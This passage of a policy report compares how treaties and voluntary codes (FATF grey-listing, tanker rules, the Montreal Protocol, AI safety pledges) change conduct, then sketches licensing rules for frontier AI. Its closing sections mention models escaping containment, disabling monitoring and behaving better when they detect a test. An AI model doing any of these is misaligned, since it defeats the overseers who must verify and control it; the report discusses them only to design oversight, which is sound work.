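The last two estimates differ widely. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's figure implies a loss of $760 million, and Lagarda and Verastegui's implies $130–260 million.

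Morse's figure depends heavily on the sample, because only ten of her 39 countries were ever listed. When later researchers reran the calculation with 135 countries, 47 of which had been listed, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on foreign direct investment.

FATF lists countries because their financial systems have problems, which could keep investors away even without a list. Investors may also leave during the evaluation, before FATF announces anything. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to address both difficulties by comparing inflows just before and just after publication, when little else should have changed. They found that inflows fell by 1.2–1.4 percentage points of GDP. This is fairly good evidence of a real but moderate effect, concentrated in developing economies and countries that trade a lot.

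It is reasonable to expect no more than that, because large banks screen their customers against dozens or hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients. They learn little about a particular company from FATF's verdict on its country.

Governments changed their laws even though the financial penalty for grey-listing may have been modest. They apparently acted because they expected serious harm, as their own bankers had told them to. An exaggerated threat can work for a long time, but it may weaken if finance ministers conclude that grey-listing costs less than they had feared.

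### Compliance on paper

Passing a law is the easiest part of FATF's programme to check and probably the cheapest to carry out. In April 2022 FATF reviewed its evaluations of 120 countries and found that 76% had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Countries did much worse on effectiveness. About half had the necessary laws on the hidden ownership of companies, but only 9% were using them effectively. JD Supra lists other weaknesses from the review, including too little awareness of the risks outside the financial sector and problems in investigating and prosecuting offences.

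Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seized about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. It put the total laundered in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, which implies seizures of roughly $3 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that governments in the EU confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

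These figures are old and rough, since nobody can count hidden money directly. They also leave out crimes that people didn't commit because laundering had become harder. Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for the recovery rate to look good.

Evidence on terrorism is no more encouraging. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing had fewer and less serious attacks, but cautions that this is only a correlation. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years after listing. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the standards reduce terrorism, since countries such as Syria and Yemen have been on the list during wars that banking laws could not have stopped.

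Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested conduct more directly in a field experiment. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. They asked for companies whose owners would be hard to trace, which FATF's standards are meant to prevent. Many firms were willing to help without proper identification. Mentioning FATF's rules in the email made no significant difference, and firms in rich countries obeyed the rules less often than those in tax havens.

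FATF has tried to close the gap between law and practice. Its current action plans include tasks such as "demonstrating an increase" in money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, and a country leaves the list only after a visit. This is better than checking only the law, but a government can still show an increase by opening 50 minor cases while leaving a well-connected launderer alone.

### How the regime scores

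| Part of the regime | Score | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | low, high, medium | Most countries pass the required laws |
| Effectiveness standards | low, medium, medium | Most countries make limited use of them |

The standards differ in precision. Two informed outsiders would usually agree on whether a country has made terrorist financing a crime, but could easily disagree on whether its supervision of banks is "substantially" effective. Delegation is medium because FATF can inspect a country, grade it and publish the result, but can't compel it to do anything. Precision can't explain the whole difference in results, since passing a law is also easier than doing years of police work.

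A low score for obligation seems fairer than a medium one, because a country breaks no law by ignoring FATF. The case for medium is that EU banks must apply extra checks to business with countries the European Commission identifies as high-risk, and the Commission's list closely follows FATF's. According to the Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*, the Commission has a mandate to identify these countries itself.

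The low score leaves out a great deal of hard law. Banks have binding duties to screen their customers and face heavy fines for neglecting them. Morse puts fines for failures in money-laundering controls at close to $2 billion in 2021, and cites a $1.1 billion penalty against Standard Chartered for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. FATF therefore shows that a system can work when the party under assessment has no legal obligation, but not that it can work when nobody has one.

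### Weaker states and abandoned customers

The pressure falls mostly on countries that had little say in the rules. FATF's members write the standards, and other countries must meet them or risk being listed. Morse notes that Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing than some of the countries it did list. A small country such as Fiji might reasonably object to spending scarce money on a crime that rarely occurs there.

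The United States is the clearest example of unequal pressure. In 2016 FATF gave it the lowest technical grade for identifying the real owners of companies, but did not list it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting requirement.

FATF says it has revised its listing process to target the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system and to give more support to those with little capacity. The June 2026 grey list included Monaco and Kuwait, but also Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen.

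Banks can also cut off a whole class of customers instead of checking them one by one, which often makes commercial sense. If a bank earns $200,000 a year from clients in a small country and careful checks would cost $300,000, it will leave, even if every client is honest. Morse says that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, and that the remaining bank can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF's lists are only part of the reason. New rules on bank capital also made this business less attractive.

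FATF tells banks not to do this and asks governments to protect remittances and humanitarian aid, but it has no direct control over the banks. Unlike a court, which can end a penalty when the offender complies, FATF can't make banks return once a country has reformed, so a penalty imposed by markets may outlast the offence. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting.

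### Why the threat works on some countries

Iran's case shows how much the threat of a FATF listing depends on access to foreign banks. In 2016, when a nuclear agreement seemed likely to restore that access, Iran agreed to an action plan and FATF suspended its call for countermeasures. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which kept most foreign banks away whatever Iran did about money laundering. Iran's reforms stalled, partly because of opposition at home, and FATF reinstated its call in 2020. North Korea has so little contact with foreign banks that a listing can barely reduce it.

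The United States is safe from the threat for the opposite reason, because few international banks could survive without dollars. Market enforcement works on the countries in between, which need foreign banks more than the banks need them. A bad grade has force only if outsiders control something the assessed party needs, such as a government's access to dollar payments or an AI developer's insurance and computing power.

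## The cases compared with larger studies of agreements

FATF persuaded most governments to rewrite their laws, although it could not bind any of them. Tanker crews often broke discharge limits that were binding, precise and enforceable in court. The table covers the commitments in AI, shipping, weapons control, industry and finance, starting with the clearest changes in conduct. Where little changed, the last column gives another possible reason for the failure or for any improvement.

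| Commitment | Score | Conduct that changed | How outsiders could verify it | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment rules | high, high, high | At least 94% of large tankers had the equipment | Fleet register, port checks | American pressure, and oil prices for tank washing |
| FATF technical standards | low, high, medium | Countries with strong laws on terrorist financing rose from about 20 to over 100 | Published laws and evaluations | A binding UN order already required such laws |
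| Chemical Weapons Convention | high, high, medium | Eight countries destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons | Inspectors at the destruction plants | The weapons had little military value |
| Seoul commitments | low, medium, low | Six companies published their first frameworks in the month of the deadline | Publication dates | Companies willing to publish were more willing to sign |
| INPO | medium, medium, medium | Fewer emergency shutdowns, lower radiation doses | Operating records | Stricter federal rules, and profit from reliable plants |
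| EU code with the AI Act | high, medium, high | OpenAI added manipulation to the risks it assesses | OpenAI's published framework | OpenAI had its own reasons |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | low, medium, low | Filters against biological and chemical misuse | Outsiders can probe the filters | Anthropic wanted to avoid a scandal |
| Responsible Care before certification | low, medium, low | Fewer accidents, but no cut in pollution | Data on individual plants | Companies chose whether to join |
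| Responsible Care with certification | low, medium, medium | None that researchers could detect | Data on individual plants | Members improved before the audits began |
| Discharge limits in a country's own waters | high, high, high | Discharges fell, but violations stayed common | Air and naval patrols | Higher oil prices |
| Discharge limits on the high seas | high, high, medium | The same | Patrols and port inspections | Higher oil prices |
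| FATF effectiveness standards | low, medium, medium | Limited use of the new laws | Evaluators' visits | Police work is harder than passing a law |
| Biological Weapons Convention | high, medium, low | Unclear, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme | Defectors and intelligence | Biological weapons are easier to hide |
| White House commitments, 2023 | low, medium, low | Unknown | Companies' own publications | Some practices were older than the pledges |
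| California's SB 53 | high, medium, high | New compliance documents, with unknown effects on testing | Public documents | The EU code asks for similar documents |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | low, low, low as signed; low, medium, low with dates | Too early to tell | Company announcements | Companies may already have had the teams and auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | high, medium, high | Not in force until January 2027 | | |
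| Council of Europe convention | high, low, low | Not yet in force | | |
| Bletchley Declaration and Dumfries House Principles | low, low, low | None clearly due to the texts | | The Bletchley summit mattered more than its declaration |

### Which combinations recur

Three of the four clearest successes score high on precision. The fourth, Seoul, scores medium overall, but the part that worked was an exact deadline. In all four, the conduct was also easy to observe. No low-precision commitment has a clear success, though most of these are too new to judge.

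Obligation predicts the results poorly. It was high for the tanker equipment rules and the chemical convention, but also for the discharge limits and the biological convention. Delegation predicts them only slightly better, because outsiders also carried out inspections or audits under FATF's effectiveness standards and the certified version of Responsible Care.

Comparing similar commitments should help to isolate each dimension, but most pairs also differ in other ways.

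| Pair | Difference in score | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment rules and discharge limits in a country's own waters | None | Visibility, penalties, number of chances to break the rule |
| Chemical and biological conventions | Precision and delegation | Ease of hiding the weapons, politics at the time |
| FATF's technical and effectiveness standards | Precision | Difficulty of the task |
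| INPO and certified Responsible Care | Obligation | Number of companies, competition, quality of inspection |
| Responsible Care before and after certification | Delegation | Few, apart from the passage of time |

In Responsible Care, the cleanest comparison, outside auditors made no detectable difference. But they checked management systems rather than emissions, so the result is weak evidence about stronger kinds of inspection.

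### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined treaties on a much larger scale in a 2022 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, describes a search of 24,096 records that found 224 quantitative evaluations. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

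Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, were the only design feature associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

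The finding suggests that medium delegation, where third parties can only watch and report, adds little. That fits certified Responsible Care better than FATF. But trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because banks and traders have their own reasons to respond. Economic agreements also tend to be far more precise than human rights agreements, and precision was not one of the four design features Hoffman and colleagues compared.

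Treating each treaty as a unit can hide differences between its rules. MARPOL contains both the equipment rules that owners obeyed and the discharge limits that crews broke, so an average for the whole treaty would describe neither. The study also converted results into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its statistical uncertainty. An effect of 2 points with an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 4, while an effect of 10 points with an uncertainty of 5 scores only 2. The scores therefore reflect how clearly researchers detected an effect more than how large it was.

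### Environmental promises without legal force

Hoffman and colleagues studied only treaties, so they could not test whether non-binding promises do better. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) used case studies to compare binding and non-binding commitments in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*. They judged commitments by whether behaviour changed in ways that helped solve the problem, and concluded that non-binding ones can achieve more. Governments are often willing to make a promise more ambitious and precise if it has no legal force.

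In 1987, for example, ministers from the countries around the North Sea made a non-binding promise to roughly halve the nutrients and hazardous substances reaching it by 1995. Most countries met the target for phosphorus, which came largely from sewage and detergents, but missed it for nitrogen, which came largely from farms. As with tankers, governments had more success where they could install equipment at a few known places. The EU also passed binding laws on sewage and farm nitrates in 1991, so the reductions were not due to the promise alone.

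### Promising only what was already planned

Governments choose which promises to make, so a good record of compliance may only mean that they chose easy ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this selection problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, despite 75% fewer rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

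The real test is depth, Downs and colleagues' term for how far a promise requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. They illustrate why it matters with a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. If one cheats on a deal to lower tariffs, the other retaliates by raising its own. Under their assumptions, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

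Arms control offers some support: the SALT II agreement of 1979 reduced the number of launchers but allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Even the Montreal Protocol may have been shallower than its precise rules suggest, since most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators more automatic.

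The agreements that ended the Cold War arms race do not fit this theory well, because they required deep cuts with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the country's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is plausible, but it also shows how much any measure of depth depends on guessing how states would have acted without an agreement.

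The Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks succeeded without penalties. This is weak evidence that companies would keep a promise to halt a profitable model, which would require a much deeper change in their behavior.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Researchers have tried to measure selection using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. They can't formally withdraw their acceptance, but the IMF doesn't reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing.

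*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) used yearly records of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76%. This gap may not be due entirely to the promise, because the IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing.

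| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Simmons, 2000 | Adjusted for measured differences between countries | Up to 27 percentage points |
| von Stein | Also modelled unmeasured differences, such as political will | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing |
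| Braumoeller and colleagues | Modelled unmeasured differences with looser assumptions | About 6 points on average, lasting a decade |

Simmons and Hopkins replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can attract countries that are already willing to comply and still hold them to their promise when circumstances change. Countries may also remove restrictions early because they plan to sign, so part of the improvement before signing may be an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins attribute most of the gap between their estimate and von Stein's to technical choices, such as how each model handled time. But their own estimate is uncertain, ranging from 4 to 43 points, and matching can't account for unmeasured differences.

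Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, found that both sides were partly right. In simulated data with a hidden cause, matching missed the true effect by at least 41%, and their own method by at most 7%. This makes their smaller estimate for Article VIII more credible, though it still depends on a statistical model. Signing probably had a real effect, but one much smaller than the 50-point gap in the raw data.

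The effect may also depend on who governs later. T. Camber Warren and co-authors found that partisan shifts in government, to the left or right, influenced compliance with Article VIII.

Selection could also explain why Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects at signing, smaller ones at ratification and none when treaties took legal force. They credit the negotiations with changing governments' attitudes, but some governments may have signed because their attitudes had already changed.

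Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with those that didn't would probably exaggerate the effect of signing, as the raw data do for Article VIII. Outsiders can still learn from this selection, because a promise that is demanding to join shows which companies are serious. Signing the White House accord required so little of companies that it showed almost nothing about how serious they were.

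### Attempts to measure the dimensions

No large study appears to have scored agreements on obligation, precision and delegation together and then measured whether conduct changed. Researchers have instead examined parts of the question.

*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe and Marks, 2016) uses 34 items to record how much authority international organisations have. This is much finer than a scale with three levels of delegation, where a medium score currently covers both OPCW inspectors, who have a legal right to enter a chemical plant, and a Responsible Care auditor whom the company hires. However, the 34 items describe an organisation's powers, not whether anyone behaves differently because of them.

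Scoring agreements by their written rules can also miss informal pressure. Koremenos (2011) argues that an agreement with no written penalties or rewards may still have ways to secure compliance. FATF is an example, since banks impose costs that its recommendations do not call for.

More delegation may reduce compliance. In *Legalization and Compliance*, Kucik, Peritz and Puig studied rulings by the World Trade Organization's appeals body from 1995 to 2015. Governments were less likely to comply on time when the judges extended earlier precedents, perhaps because these rulings removed flexibility that governments had deliberately kept. However, a government that complies late with a demanding ruling may still change its policies more than one that complies promptly with an easy ruling.

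### How far the cases support a general claim

Only about ten of the schemes have a record long enough to judge, and they are not a random sample. Scholars wrote about tankers and nuclear plants partly because the results were striking. Three levels each of precision, obligation and delegation allow 27 combinations, and the commitments cover just ten of them. Some of the cases also involve the same companies, ships or governments, so they are not independent tests.

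Hindsight is another problem, because someone who knows that a rule worked may read its wording as more precise than it seemed at the time. Scorers who saw only the texts might disagree with several of the medium ratings.

Ten cases are therefore too few to estimate how much each dimension contributes, or to show that a particular combination usually works. But they can disprove universal claims, because one counterexample is enough. The discharge limits disprove the claim that binding, precise rules backed by courts always work, and FATF disproves the claim that governments will change their laws to meet a standard only if it binds them.

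## Designing rules for catastrophic AI risks

Rules against catastrophic AI risks have to work before the harm happens, because a society that loses control of a powerful model may have no chance to correct the mistake. A tanker owner who pays a fine, by contrast, can run a cleaner ship next year. High average compliance is also less reassuring for AI than for tankers. Tanker rules kept most of the oil out of the sea with 94% of owners complying. But if each of five AI developers independently has a 94% chance of obeying a vital safety rule, the chance that all five obey it is only about 73% (0.94 to the fifth power).

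Companies also hold nearly all the evidence. A port official could board a tanker and look for the equipment, but a failed safety test may exist only as a file on the developer's servers. The technology changes within months, too. OpenAI released four models in about seven months of 2026, while FATF's evaluations run on a six-year cycle.

A developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, describes the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race".

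### What outsiders can check in advance

Connor Martin, in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, applies a useful legal test. When the US government negotiates security terms with a foreign investor, the terms must by law be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. A promise that a model "will remain under control" fails this test, because nobody can verify it before the model is in use. But an inspector can verify that a company has taken particular steps:

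- **Tests:** An assessor can confirm that the company tested the version it plans to use, read the logs and repeat a sample of the runs.
- **Security controls:** A hired team can try to steal the model's weights, and an inspector can check that no employee is able to copy them alone.
- **Access:** Assessors know when they got access and whether they could use the model without its safeguards.
- **Reports:** Anyone can check a publication date against a deadline, and the contents against a list.

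These steps resemble the tanker equipment rules and have a similar weakness, since a company can take all of them and still have a dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes model evaluation as an immature science. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result, and the UK's AI institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

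Researchers also disagree about what a test should have to prove. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti argues that if a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not prove that it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

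The burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear, as they were when Anthropic could neither rule out nor confirm that its models had crossed a biological threshold. In such cases, the release goes ahead if the regulator has to prove danger but is delayed if the developer has to prove safety. A precise rule would assign the burden before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each side will favour the interpretation that suits it.

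### How governments updated the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a binding rule can stay precise while the science changes. It first required rich countries to halve their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer to comply, and a fund paid much of their extra cost.

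| Step | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. |
| Proposal | A government's proposed adjustment circulates at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. |
| Decision | Governments seek consensus. Failing that, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. |
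| Effect | The new limit binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification. |

This procedure covers only chemicals already under control. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which governments must ratify. But governments can't opt out of tighter limits on existing chemicals, though they can opt out of amendments to the technical rules for tankers.

The technical panel drew many of its members from companies that made or used the chemicals, since those companies knew which substitutes worked. That could have let industry control the advice, but the members' interests differed. Manufacturers with a substitute to sell gained from an early deadline, while companies that still needed CFCs gained from a late one.

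Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have phased out about 99% of the production and use of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. When Russia warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline, the other parties combined pressure with foreign money, and Russia closed its CFC factories around 2000. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments a reason to join. The treaty was not the only cause of the phase-out, because substitutes were profitable for some large producers.

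The most instructive breach came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Governments had relied on each country's own figures, but scientists could check them by sampling the air.

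The protocol scores high on precision, high on obligation and medium on delegation. AI regulators could copy how it separates a lasting duty from the numbers that implement it. They would need to move much faster than the protocol, whose notice periods alone take a year. They also have no equivalent of the atmosphere, where evidence of a breach collects beyond the offender's control. Records of chips and electricity use might reveal a large training run, but they wouldn't show whether the resulting model had failed a safety test.

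### Who chooses the assessor, and who can stop a model

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US stockbrokers under government supervision. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a federal framework that relies on government examiners instead.

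Congress is considering a third approach. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies fall in this top tier, which has thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | How the assessor gets access | Who could stop a model |
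|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, whose board includes independent experts | Mostly the industry | Companies volunteer models up to 30 days before release | Nobody at first, but later a model would have to pass to enter the US market |
| ARI's federal framework | The federal government | The government, as the examiners' employer | Examiners check each developer against binding standards | The government, if Congress gives it that power |
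| FRONTIER Act | The company, from among licensed verifiers | Presumably the company | The law requires the largest developers to have a verifier | The verifier's main task is to judge the company's framework |
| Hungary's proposal | Presumably the EU | Presumably the EU | EU safety teams work inside the company | The European Commission, under its existing powers |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | An international network of AI safety institutes | Presumably governments | Audits are compulsory above a computing-power threshold | The institutes, which could pause development |

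Hassabis's plan has the widest support among company leaders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Industry money could pay for scarce experts and large-scale testing. Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, develop secret tests that companies can't train their models to pass, and coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

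FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former enforcement chief considered its fines so low that some large brokerages found paying them cheaper than complying. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory testing. Hassabis's essay lacks one, saying only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests prove effective, so companies could debate for years whether they had.

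A review before release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing. Hungary's proposed teams would already have been on site. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues goes further because its institutes could stop development as well as release. It would also reduce companies' fear of losing to foreign rivals. But the United States and China would both have to accept outside authority over their leading developers, and neither seems close to doing so.

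ARI would let accredited private verifiers assist the government's examiners only once there is a robust market of verifiers that can resist control by the companies under review. Waiting seems sensible, because verifiers competing for about five clients have a strong reason to please them. Government examiners can also fail, even when they work inside the companies they oversee. US bank regulators have long stationed staff at the largest banks, and about 65 examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders lost more than $6 billion on positions whose danger the examiners had missed.

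A government assessor needs protection from political pressure by ministers as well as from pressure by companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Kahn notes that one director left after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic.

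Companies still choose their own assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four, including METR, ahead of the White House accord's December deadline for auditors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

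More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar frontier companies from owning their evaluators or making payment depend on the findings, and would give evaluators full editorial control. These conditions would exclude the worst arrangements, but a company could still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator that criticized it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors, which would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

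Someone still has to act on an independent assessor's findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems testers find.

### Licences, liability, procurement and insurance

Only a licence can reliably stop a dangerous model before it causes harm. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal evaluation of models above a computing-power threshold and impose steep daily fines on developers that deploy a model without complying, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A licence also partly addresses the worry about rivals, since every company selling in the country needs one. Kahn points out that it would not cover a foreign government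 that built a model for its own military.

The United States has already come close to licensing AI models without passing a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and LawAI, a legal research institute, called the result "a de facto licensing regime". The order was binding, but it could not replace a published standard from which developers could learn in advance what would be acceptable.

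A House bill from July would give the government explicit authority to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wants any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. These limits would slow officials down but also make it harder to use a safety power to punish a company for its politics.

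Liability doesn't require a regulator to predict danger, but it works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would benefit from a precaution that costs $50 million and removes the risk. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million, and it would skip the precaution if it cared only about money.

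Compulsory insurance could give insurers a reason to check AI developers' safety measures before an accident, as it did with tankers and nuclear plants. US nuclear owners share a pool of about $16 billion for the damage from an accident. An AI insurer with a similar limit would have a financial reason to prevent losses only up to that amount. It would also have to set premiums without a record of past catastrophes, so it might charge every developer much the same or refuse to cover any of them.

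Procurement is quicker than the other tools because a government can require testing and access in its next contract without waiting for a new law. It can also demand the records before it pays. But a developer can refuse the contract, and the agency buying the model may want the model's dangerous abilities. Procurement is therefore a good way to try out a test that a licensing law could later require.

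### A vague pledge, rewritten

A developer's pledge to "take appropriate steps to keep our most capable models under human control" would score low on precision, obligation and delegation. The table shows the pledge rewritten as a licensing rule. The numbers are illustrative, and a real regulator would need evidence to choose them.

| Part of the rule | New wording, in short |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | Every developer that has spent more than $10 billion on AI over three years |
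| When it applies | Before a new model can act on the company's own systems, and again before release |
| Containment test | The model attempts 1,000 tasks on a sealed copy of the company's network, with planted flaws that offer ways to escape or disable monitoring. A single escape or disabled monitor is a failure. |
| Shutdown drill | Staff must stop every running copy within ten minutes of an unannounced order, once a quarter |
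| Assessor | The regulator chooses the assessor and pays from a levy on developers. The assessor publishes its findings within 30 days, and only the regulator may remove dangerous details. |
| Approval | The model stays off the company's systems and the market until the regulator approves it. The regulator has 30 days to decide, and the company can appeal to a court. |
| Incidents | The company reports any real escape within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody |
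| Breach | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and an order to stop using the model |
| Updates | A technical panel can replace the tests every three months |

The new version scores high on obligation, precision and delegation. The company can't opt out, two informed outsiders would agree on whether a model had escaped, and the regulator can block the model and penalise a breach. The duty to stay in control remains in the law while the panel changes the tests, as under the Montreal Protocol. The panel could tighten a test at 30 days' notice but would have to wait longer and publish its reasons before loosening one.

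The assessors would be the cheapest part. Employing twenty for each of five companies, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $50 million a year, far less than the cost of delay. If a company releases four models a year and delays each by 30 days, it loses $1.2 billion in revenue, assuming each model would have earned an extra $10 million a day. Customers also have to wait for better models, including for medicine and defence against hackers. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face resorted to a Chinese model to fight an autonomous cyberattack because safeguards on American models had hampered its defence.

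The rule would also create security risks, because more outsiders would handle secrets that thieves want. A containment test could let a model escape unless the test network had no outside connection. The rule also applies only after training, while Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Covering that period would require on-site examiners with the power to pause a run, and would cause many more delays.

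### The case for staying flexible

An exact number can look more meaningful than it is. If a model never escapes in 1,000 independent test runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its escape rate is below about 0.3%. A company that runs a million tasks a day could still face up to about 3,000 escapes daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an escape, and even those would be weak evidence if the model detected the test and behaved better than usual.

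Computing-power thresholds have a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or computing power used to generate training data. Proposed treaty thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies based on their spending, as the redrafted rule does, though a company might respond by moving some spending to a partner.

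Some concepts may not be ready for a precise rule. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers the FRONTIER Act partly because its verifiers would judge whether a company's framework is adequate, without the law fixing technical standards. This could work the way broad wording does at INPO, but INPO's inspectors don't depend on the plant they grade for their next contract.

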